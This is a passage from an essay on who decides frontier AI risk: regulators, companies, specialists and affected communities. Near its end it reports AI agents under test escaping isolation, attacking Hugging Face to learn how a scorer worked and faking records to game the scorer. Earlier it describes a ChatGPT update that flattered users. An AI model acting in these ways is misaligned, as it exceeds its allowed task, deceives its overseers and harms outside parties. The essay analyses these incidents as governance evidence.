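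The companies that develop general-purpose models had separate workshops with the chairs. The lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in *Coded for privileged access* (2025) that civil society groups had far fewer chances to take part. Some of this inequality came from the AI Act itself, which allows the Commission's AI Office to invite model developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics may "support the process". The Commission could reasonably reply that the companies know how their models work and have to carry out the code. That justifies asking them technical questions, but it is a weaker reason for giving them more influence over which harms matter.

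The list of harms did change during the drafting. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers should address. By the third draft, the chairs had moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. The final code names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
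- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over what they find. Company lobbying could explain the change. So could the chairs' reading of the Act, which ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, whereas much simpler systems can also discriminate. The companies' extra access gave them an opportunity to influence the chairs, but it does not prove that they succeeded.

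The Commission has the last word on whether a company complies. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models. Companies that signed the code have to supply their frameworks to the AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can try to show compliance in another way.

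### California's definition of catastrophe

In California, elected politicians decided what counts as a catastrophe. Their first bill, Senate Bill 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had supported the bill, while the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had opposed it. Newsom then asked Li and two other academics to lead a group of experts, whose recommendations helped shape Senate Bill 53. He signed that law in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

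SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
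- escaped the control of its developer or user

Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework if they have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

Anyone can read these numbers and object to them, which is an advantage over a threshold that a company chose in private. But the definition counts each incident separately. If a model helped with one attack that killed 51 people, the incident would be large enough to count, but if it helped with ten separate attacks that killed 40 people each, none of them would be, although 400 people would have died. The definition also gives no probability, whereas HSE's limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths comes with a maximum frequency. California's legislators set the number of casualties and left each company to decide how likely such an incident would have to be before it acted.

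The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. Each fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, even for the smallest company required to publish a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear, and the vague wording of many frameworks makes this harder to settle. For example, if a company promised to pause "as appropriate" and then continued, it would not be clear that it had broken its promise.

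### A standards body run by the companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing a joint standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September 2026 for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its standards would cover how companies test a model before release, how they report safety incidents and how outside auditors earn certification (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

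The planned AI body is modelled on FINRA, an organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the new body has no equivalent of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government agency that oversees FINRA. FINRA's by-laws also require its board to have more public members than industry members, which limits the firms' influence, although most of the public members are not ordinary investors. The reported plans for the AI body include no comparable rule and no seats for workers, users or local communities. Its working group has considered several well-known figures for chief executive, but appointing a famous outsider would not make up for those missing seats.

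The companies originally wanted federal oversight, Stan reports, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the three companies as going ahead on their own. Their specialists will probably write much of the technical content, but politicians and executives decided who would oversee the body.

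### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

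- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

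The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. In principle, the arrangement would fill several of the gaps that SaferAI found, since many frameworks lacked internal audit and board oversight. But the reports go to directors, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them or sets a limit on acceptable risk. An auditor could confirm that every control works while the company releases a model whose remaining risk most people would find unacceptable.

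Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, though the signatories left open the possibility of turning it into law. The companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw it as a balance between regulation and freedom to innovate. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the country should put so much faith in self-policing after models had broken into outside systems. Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

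Five days later, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among its members the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, but he did not promise those groups membership.

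| Arrangement | Who wrote the terms | Who judges compliance | What the public can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Independent chairs, with input from nearly 1,000 participants | European Commission | Comment on drafts through organisations |
| California's SB 53 | Elected legislature and governor | State attorney general and courts | Vote, and read published frameworks |
| Standards Authority (planned) | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Enforcement powers undecided | No reported role |
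| White House accord | The president and company leaders | Auditors reporting to company boards | No role in the four layers |

Specialists contribute to all four, but they don't make the final decision in any of them. They come closest in Europe, where the chairs drafted the text, though the Commission and member states still had to endorse it.

### Executives and officials against the experts

The critics argue that specialists take decisions away from the public. A rival explanation is that executives and officials make the decisions, leave the public out, and listen to specialists when it suits them. Austin similarly argues that a handful of executives and officials decide in private meetings without political accountability. Austin quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". This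 is a judgement about acceptable risk that no evaluation could establish, and Altman can act on it because he runs the company.

Cases help distinguish between the two explanations only when following specialists' advice would cost a company money or require a politician to give up a goal. If the advice is easy to follow, an executive would take it under either explanation.

Several of these support the rival explanation. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The people who gave the warnings had the relevant knowledge, but it did not give them power over the decision. Hindsight may make the warnings look clearer than they were, because executives at a large company hear many warnings and most do not come true. Still, the report matches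 what the rival explanation predicts.

The US government has also resisted what many specialists asked for. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Two months later, Trump promised never to stifle the technology and rejected calls for "guardrails". The accord's four layers include no means of slowing development. Austin reports that Trump had earlier threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against companies that tried to slow down.

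The letter is weaker evidence about power inside the companies. Its signatories may have gone to the government because their employers ignored them, or because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. The 1,100 signatories also do not speak for every specialist, and many who did not sign may think that development should go faster. A politician who overrules one group of experts can often find another that agrees with the decision, as Newsom could when he vetoed SB 1047.

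In the most disputed case, OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

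Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company has good reasons to protect secrets, since a leak could expose users or help someone steal a model. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the company decides what its researchers may tell an outside evaluator and can dismiss those who break its rules. An evaluator that relies on such conversations is therefore less independent than it looks. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company, but not those who report it to outside evaluators such as METR.

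In other cases, companies have been cautious. OpenAI restricted its own work on Astra when its specialists could not rule out the Critical level, and Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 for a similar reason. On 28 September, the day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Stopping a release is expensive, so executives do sometimes follow safety advice that costs them money. They probably overrule their staff less often than the known cases suggest, because agreement attracts much less attention than a dismissal or a leaked warning.

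It is also hard to treat executives and officials as a single group with a shared interest in keeping control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei outlined legislation that would take some decisions away from companies like his own:

- mandatory risk assessments, testing by outsiders and evaluators inside the companies
- government power to block risky training
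- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one

Amodei opposes a general pause. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had backed his earlier call for a slowdown in September. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. That worry deserves an answer, because large companies can afford compliance costs that might ruin a small competitor, and they employ or fund many of the people qualified to evaluate models. But a government that can block training could also block Anthropic's. Of the proposed measures, that power would do the most to put the final decision in the hands of people outside the companies. The others would mainly give specialists more access and time, and all the measures remain an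 executive's proposals until legislators act.

The rival explanation therefore best fits the final decision, where executives and officials have the last word and can overrule specialists, even well-informed and numerous ones. It fits less well with the earlier choices of which threats to test for, which tasks to use and what score counts as a pass. If nobody chose to test for a danger, executives rarely need to overrule a specialist about it, and the public has no obvious moment to object.

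### Borrowed legitimacy

Estlund argued that knowledge does not justify a right to command. If specialists can be ignored or dismissed, their knowledge also cannot be the source of the authority that companies and governments exercise over AI. Altman's power comes from corporate law and the board that employs him, and Trump's comes from an election and the constitution. Both would keep that power even if every evaluator resigned.

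Specialists' findings may instead make a decision easier to accept when it was made for other reasons. A company that wants to release a model can point to tests, outside assessors and a safety committee, and people may then see a choice about acceptable risk as a technical result. The White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. On the same day, according to Rugaber and colleagues, Altman said that OpenAI needed to make very confident safety claims "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". Reassurance is legitimate if the evidence is good, and people have every reason to want tested models. It becomes misleading when the evidence addresses a narrower question than the one that worries people. For example, tests may show whether the controls work when people want to know whether the danger is worth it.

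One way to tell the difference is to check whether a decision-maker treats unwelcome findings the same way as welcome ones. OpenAI's halted rollout suggests that an unwelcome finding can influence a decision, while the reported warnings suggest that it sometimes does not. Audits of the kind that Brundage and colleagues propose could settle such questions by comparing what staff recommended with what executives did. Today's public reports usually describe the tests and the outcome but include little about who disagreed.

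This weakens one step in the critics' argument, the claim that specialists' findings steer binding decisions. Findings do so only when someone with power has promised to follow them or chooses to. Workers or users on a company's evaluation team would have no more power than the specialists have, since the chief executive could still reject the team's recommendations. Taking influence away from specialists could leave the public worse off if executives then had fewer people around them able to contradict them.

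Legislators can decide what must follow from an expert finding, as California began to do when it made companies' frameworks enforceable. An elected president can claim a mandate that no company has, but a voluntary accord that six companies negotiated with the White House has less democratic support than a statute, because no legislature debated it and nobody can enforce it in court.

Specialists have some leverage over a company that relies on their approval. They can refuse to endorse a safety claim, resign, or explain to an outside evaluator why they disagree. Talking to an evaluator works only if their employer allows it or the law protects it.

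## What workers, users and affected communities know, and how it drops out

People outside the companies also learn things about AI that are relevant to its dangers, but they usually have no evaluator to tell. A nurse may notice which chatbot answers patients act on, and someone who lives beside a data centre may notice a new smell at night. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this kind of specialist knowledge experience-based expertise, because people gain it by living or working with something, without needing formal credentials.

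An outsider's observation can drop out at several points before it affects a decision about a model:

- The harm may be outside the scope of the assessment. Large-scale discrimination, for example, moved to a list of additional risks while the chairs were drafting Europe's code of practice.
- The observation may not count as evidence, because it arrives as a story or a feeling while everything else arrives as a score.
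- Evaluators may test the model apart from the workplace, home or neighbourhood where the harm arises.
- They may test it before release, when few outsiders have used it.
- A contract, a trade secret or the privacy of a conversation may keep the people who know from telling anyone.

A company can miss what workers, users and affected communities know without acting in bad faith. The legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, cited in an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that the routines that make a company efficient can also filter out the information about risk that regulators want it to find.

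### Testing a model and testing its use

Most evaluations of frontier AI test the model by itself. A sociotechnical assessment, the kind Lazar and Nelson wanted, also covers the setting in which people use the model, including its rules, pressures and ways of catching mistakes.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay criticises the "if-then" reasoning behind capability thresholds for starting with an ability and then looking for a path to harm. The essay proposes starting with the harm and working back through everything that helps to produce it. It compares AI governance to the rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina. Engineers built a $14.5 billion flood control system because a levee had failed, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

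*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar lesson from disasters such as the Challenger explosion, that accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as its designers intended. One of its examples is a model that American health providers used to find patients who needed extra care. The model used the cost of patients' past care to measure how ill they were. Black patients spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been worried about bias. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this. Someone who had worked in a clinic for poor patients might have pointed out that low spending on care does not mean a patient is healthy.

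| | Model-level assessment | Sociotechnical assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An ability the model might have | A harm to particular people |
| What assessors examine | The model's answers and actions in tests | The model with its users, staff, rules and surroundings |
| Who can add knowledge | Mostly scientists and engineers | Also patients, workers and neighbours |
| What it may miss | Harms that depend on how people use the model | Dangers in settings nobody chose to study |

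Model-level tests make sense where a single ability is dangerous almost anywhere. If a model can help a novice obtain a pathogen, a company would learn little more by studying each place the model is used. A general-purpose model also has far too many uses for anyone to examine them all. The Knight essay therefore proposes that organisations using AI assess their own uses, with help from outsiders who understand the risks. A hospital could do this for a diagnostic tool, though it would still depend on the developer for information about the model.

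Kroll and colleagues go further and reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. That position has become harder to defend since models broke into outside companies' systems in 2026. Both the test setting and the model's own behaviour can contribute to such an incident.

### Cumbrian sheep farmers after Chernobyl

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of northern England. British scientists and political leaders dismissed the effects as negligible. Then, on 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria, and said the ban would last about three weeks. Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) draws on long interviews with hill farmers about what followed.

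The forecast came from studies of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so plants kept absorbing it and lambs kept eating the plants. After three weeks the government extended the ban indefinitely. Griffiths (2012), then the Welsh health minister, said the original restrictions covered 9,800 farm holdings and more than 4 million sheep across the United Kingdom. Eight Cumbrian farms were still under restriction in 2012, and the controls ended that June, almost 26 years after the forecast.

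The farmers in Wynne's account knew about sheep, grass and the running of a hill farm, though nothing in it suggests that they knew the soil chemistry. When officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley pastures until the radiation fell, the farmers knew the lambs would strip the scarce valley grass within days, which would harm the next year's breeding. One official mentioned straw as feed, and a farmer told Wynne he had never heard of a sheep that would look at it. Some farmers followed the advice to wait, then lost their compensation because they had not sold their lambs within the set period.

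The clearest case was an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread it on hillside plots in different concentrations and fenced sheep in to compare the results. The farmers warned that sheep accustomed to open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, but later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

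Farmers also watched inspectors check their sheep for radiation. One recalled that 13 or 14 sheep failed a check, and that the inspector tested them again and got the number down to three. The farmer pointed out that the counter has to be held against the animal, and sheep jump about. Official statements about contamination sounded much more certain than these readings were, and Wynne found that such false certainty damaged the scientists' credibility on other questions.

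One of those questions was where the caesium had come from. Many farmers suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant, because the authorities had kept so much secret about a fire there in 1957. Scientists answered that the ratio of two forms of caesium pointed to Chernobyl. The ratio was about 2 to 1 in fresh fallout and about 10 to 1 in older material from Sellafield. Officials later conceded that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were therefore right to doubt the official story, but the concession did not confirm one farmer's belief that steam from the plant's cooling towers was carrying contamination onto the hills.

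Wynne's study is good evidence that practical knowledge can expose mistakes in an experiment or a policy, but it offers less support for letting lay people replace specialists. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known the caesium would persist and had warned the government, which ignored them. If they were right, listening to a wider range of scientists could have prevented the worst error. Published cases may also exaggerate how often local knowledge does better than expert knowledge. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* notes that cases in which it appeared to do so have become "favored sites" for study.

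The farmers gained little from being right. The scientists did not admit making a serious mistake, and Wynne reports no change that gave farmers a say in the restrictions.

### AIDS activists and drug trials

American AIDS activists changed how scientists worked. In the late 1980s, researchers testing AIDS drugs strictly limited who could join a trial and which other medicines participants could use, in order to get clean data. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes Terry Sutton, an activist who hoped an experimental drug would keep an infection from blinding him. The trial excluded him because he had already taken another drug for the same condition.

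Patients knew how people behave when a trial is their only route to a drug that might save them. Some lied to get in, and others secretly took other medicines. Activists argued that rules meant to keep the data clean were making it less reliable, and that trials should be more like ordinary treatment.

The activists learned the science so that researchers would listen to them. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other activists. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he came to regard Harrington as a sophisticated contributor. Activists also found allies. Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which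 use uniform groups of patients, from "pragmatic" ones, which accept the untidiness of real medical practice. The activists took the pragmatic side in a debate that specialists were already having.

Researchers then opened trials to a wider range of patients and allowed more of them to take other medicines. Activists became voting members of the committees that oversaw AIDS drug development at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. They also attended the meetings where advisers to the Food and Drug Administration considered new drugs for approval.

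The activists won these seats through pressure as well as knowledge. More than 1,000 people protested at the headquarters of each agency, in 1988 and 1990. Researchers also needed patients to join their trials and follow the rules, and activists could influence whether patients did so, which gave them far more bargaining power than the Cumbrian farmers had.

The activists' social position also helped them become credible. Most of the leaders were white, middle-class, well-educated men. Epstein describes a divide within the movement between "lay expert" activists and "lay lay" ones, and one activist later said that she had represented activists and never people with AIDS in general. Some of those who learned the most came to favour the stricter kind of trial that the movement had attacked, and other activists thought they had lost touch. Epstein explains how the activists became credible,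 but he does not measure whether the revised trials found better drugs or found them sooner.

People outside AI companies would find it hard to get involved in tests for biological weapons in the same way, because a company can run them with a few dozen recruits. Companies depend on the public much more for ordinary products, and they use people's ratings to train their models.

### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

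On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. In training, the company had started to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

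Before its release, the model did well on most automated tests of its behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. They were more likely to return every day, according to employees quoted in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance. Some staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the scores over their impression, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

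Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The investigation reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users and set up a channel to discuss the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that managers approved the release because they put engagement first.

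Users had given an even earlier sign. In March, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), Sam Altman and other leaders received a flood of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The senders were delighted, so their emails would have been easy to mistake for praise.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, users' reactions and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to The Decoder, the previous version also had problems with sycophancy.

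A trial before release can miss a serious harm partly because ChatGPT has so many users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million a week. Suppose, using invented figures, that an update seriously harms one user in 100,000 and is first tested on 50,000 users. The trial would have a 61% chance of including nobody the update would harm, while the full release would harm 5,000 people. Even if the trial did include one of them, a single bad rating among 50,000 would hardly change the average.

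Users' complaints helped to expose the problem in April, which their ratings had helped to cause. OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it directly. These comments could be more useful than ratings, since a thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer at that moment.

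OpenAI's own experienced model designers sensed the trouble before release. Specialist knowledge can evidently be left out too when nobody has quantified it.

### Harms that surfaced through families and courts

According to OpenAI, the tests that could block a model's release mostly looked for harm by malicious users, although the company also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. A lonely or delusional person is not malicious and may never ask a question like those in the tests. Long conversations can also weaken a model's safety training, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out. A chatbot that answers one question about suicide well may respond differently after weeks of talk. Relatives who read the conversations afterwards may be the first to see the whole pattern.

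Several families have sued over such conversations. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother who alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in San Francisco in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* explains that it is still unsettled whether the law can hold a frontier developer responsible for such deaths.

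These are allegations. Suicide usually has more than one cause, and a chat log cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of how common the harm is, because most users never sue and nobody sues over a conversation that helped. But a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, which a grieving parent cannot force it to do by writing to customer support.

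### Data labellers and other workers

Data labellers sort, rate and correct the material that models learn from. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. The company wanted to train a filter to recognise such text, so these workers were building part of its safety system. Labellers are well placed to notice when instructions are unclear or a quota leaves too little time for a difficult passage, and either problem could make a filter less reliable. But they often work for contractors under confidentiality agreements, so the developer and the public may not hear about these problems.

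Labellers in Nairobi launched the Data Labelers Association in early 2025 to campaign for fair pay, proper contracts and mental health support. Unions formed a global alliance of content moderators in the same city that April. Both have concentrated on working conditions and not asked for a role in setting capability thresholds. Still, an association can pass on a worker's complaint about a faulty labelling guide without naming the worker.

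Larger unions have focused on how employers use AI. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the AFL-CIO wants states to stop AI from monitoring workers and from making healthcare decisions without human oversight. The Teamsters union, which represents many drivers, wants a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and self-driving truck.

Workers' experience supports some of these demands better than others. A nurse who has seen colleagues follow a computer's advice without checking it has direct evidence about oversight in hospitals. Companies argue that human drivers cause too many deaths, and crash records are a better guide to whether self-driving vehicles are safer than a driver's knowledge of roads. Drivers also have an interest in keeping their jobs, which gives them a fair claim to a say in the decision but is not evidence about the crash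 rate.

### A data centre in Memphis

Communities near data centres face dangers that no test of a model could detect. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a large data centre in southwest Memphis, near Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood with long-standing industrial pollution. The company powered it partly with gas turbines that had no air permits. The county health department said it had no authority over turbines that stayed in one place for less than a year.

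In the spring of 2025, the mayor said that only 15 of the 35 turbines on the site were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which was working with local opponents, published thermal images that appeared to show 33 of them giving off heat. The city then paid for air tests, which found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered. The law center objected that the tests had left out ozone, a main ingredient of smog. As in Cumbria, officials' reassurance depended on what they had decided to measure. In July the health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

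In Memphis, the opponents' best evidence came from a thermal camera and people who knew how to use it. The case therefore shows a community finding its own specialists more than it shows lay knowledge defeating expertise. Most communities would struggle to do the same. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) calls for money and organisation so that worker and community groups can take part where the key decisions are made.

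### Whether other laws and agencies can handle these harms

Defenders of the current approach can argue that a frontier safety framework is the wrong place to deal with smog, dismissals or a chatbot's tone. Environmental, labour and consumer law already cover much of this.

Recent events give this reply some support. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that five private plaintiffs filed suits at about the same time. Many of the states' claims resemble ones that Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media, and the states did not have to wait for a new capability threshold to be written before suing.

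But courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, and an agency may decide, as the Memphis health department did at first, that a problem is outside its powers. States may also find it harder to fill these gaps. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that lets the federal government sue states over their AI laws and withhold grants from them, according to the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which opposes it.

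If every such harm were sent to another agency, the safety specialists would also lose some evidence. Long before the April update, researchers had worried about AI systems that pursue human approval above all else, and ChatGPT then did something close to that while hundreds of millions of people were using it. A user's complaint about flattery can reveal that a training method is failing, which matters to anyone who hopes to control more capable models with similar methods. Other agencies could deal with the harm and still pass the information on to the specialists.

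### Affected people disagree

Anyone collecting this knowledge also has to decide whom to ask. Bomey reports that unions for electricians and plumbers have joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on building data centres, because construction brings their members work. Arthur Wheaton, who studies labour at Cornell University, told Bomey that "there is no single voice for labor". An electrician who hopes to wire the next data centre and a family living beside its turbines are both affected, but they may want opposite things.

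The AFT, which has 1.8 million members, has changed its position. In the summer of 2025 it wanted a "seat at the table" with the companies that make AI tools for schools, according to Sparks (2026). By May 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, was calling for schools to sharply reduce students' use of technology, though the AFT stressed that she did not want a total ban on AI.

In September, Weingarten turned to catastrophic risk, saying that warnings that rogue AI agents could dominate or even extinguish humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction" (VitalLaw, *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*). Three years earlier, the AFL-CIO, to which the AFT belongs, had signed the open letter against the Bletchley summit's focus on remote existential risks.

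Critics of the specialists therefore cannot assume that workers would put present harms first, though Weingarten may not speak for every teacher. ChatGPT's users have no such representative, so anyone who wants to know what they would accept has to ask them through a survey or a citizens' assembly.

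## The case for leaving catastrophic risk to specialists

People who would leave catastrophic risk to specialists can accept that Memphis residents should have a say about gas turbines, and nurses about hospital software, but still see little point in asking the public about an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. Five arguments support that position.

1. The facts are technical. Whether a model can help design a pathogen or break into a power grid depends on biology, computer security and machine learning, and a vote cannot change the answer.
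2. Some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model helps with a weapon would also help an attacker.
3. Decisions may be urgent. No public body could have met and deliberated in the few days that OpenAI took to restrict Astra.
4. Nobody has lived through a loss of control. The Cumbrian farmers knew hill sheep from long experience, but no community has comparable knowledge of an AI system that people cannot shut down.
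5. Everyone is exposed. People who live beside a data centre can claim a special say because they breathe its fumes, while a pandemic threatens everybody, so no group has a better claim than any other.

The arguments are stronger together. Citizens can learn technical facts, as the AIDS activists did, but this takes time and access to information, and they may have neither if the decision is urgent and the information is secret. If they also have no relevant experience, they can contribute little to the estimate. The last argument is a reply to the complaint of injustice. A factory owner may avoid the smoke by living upwind of the chimney, but an AI researcher would die in the same pandemic as everyone else, and so has a strong reason to judge the danger carefully.

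### What investigators learned inside OpenAI

An incident in July 2026 shows how much can depend on specialists with access. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI at first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

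Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, then spent six days at the company. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives a different main motive. The researchers had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

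The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the required way, so many of the agents had impossible tasks. Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test that led them to believe an automated scorer would check how they got the answers and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

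Hugging Face's engineers could see an intruder in their systems but not why it was there. The reason affects what a company should do next. If the agents were only trying to get answers, guarding the answers better might be enough. But the investigators also pointed to the impossible tasks and the failure to keep the agents apart.

The investigators could also examine whether the agents were plotting against people, a more alarming possibility. In about 7% of the records, an agent had at some point faked what it was doing. The cases they found were small trials, and whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter their records, they were trying to fool the scorer, not a human. This is only partly reassuring, because agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90% of the 533 already using the shared channel joined in.

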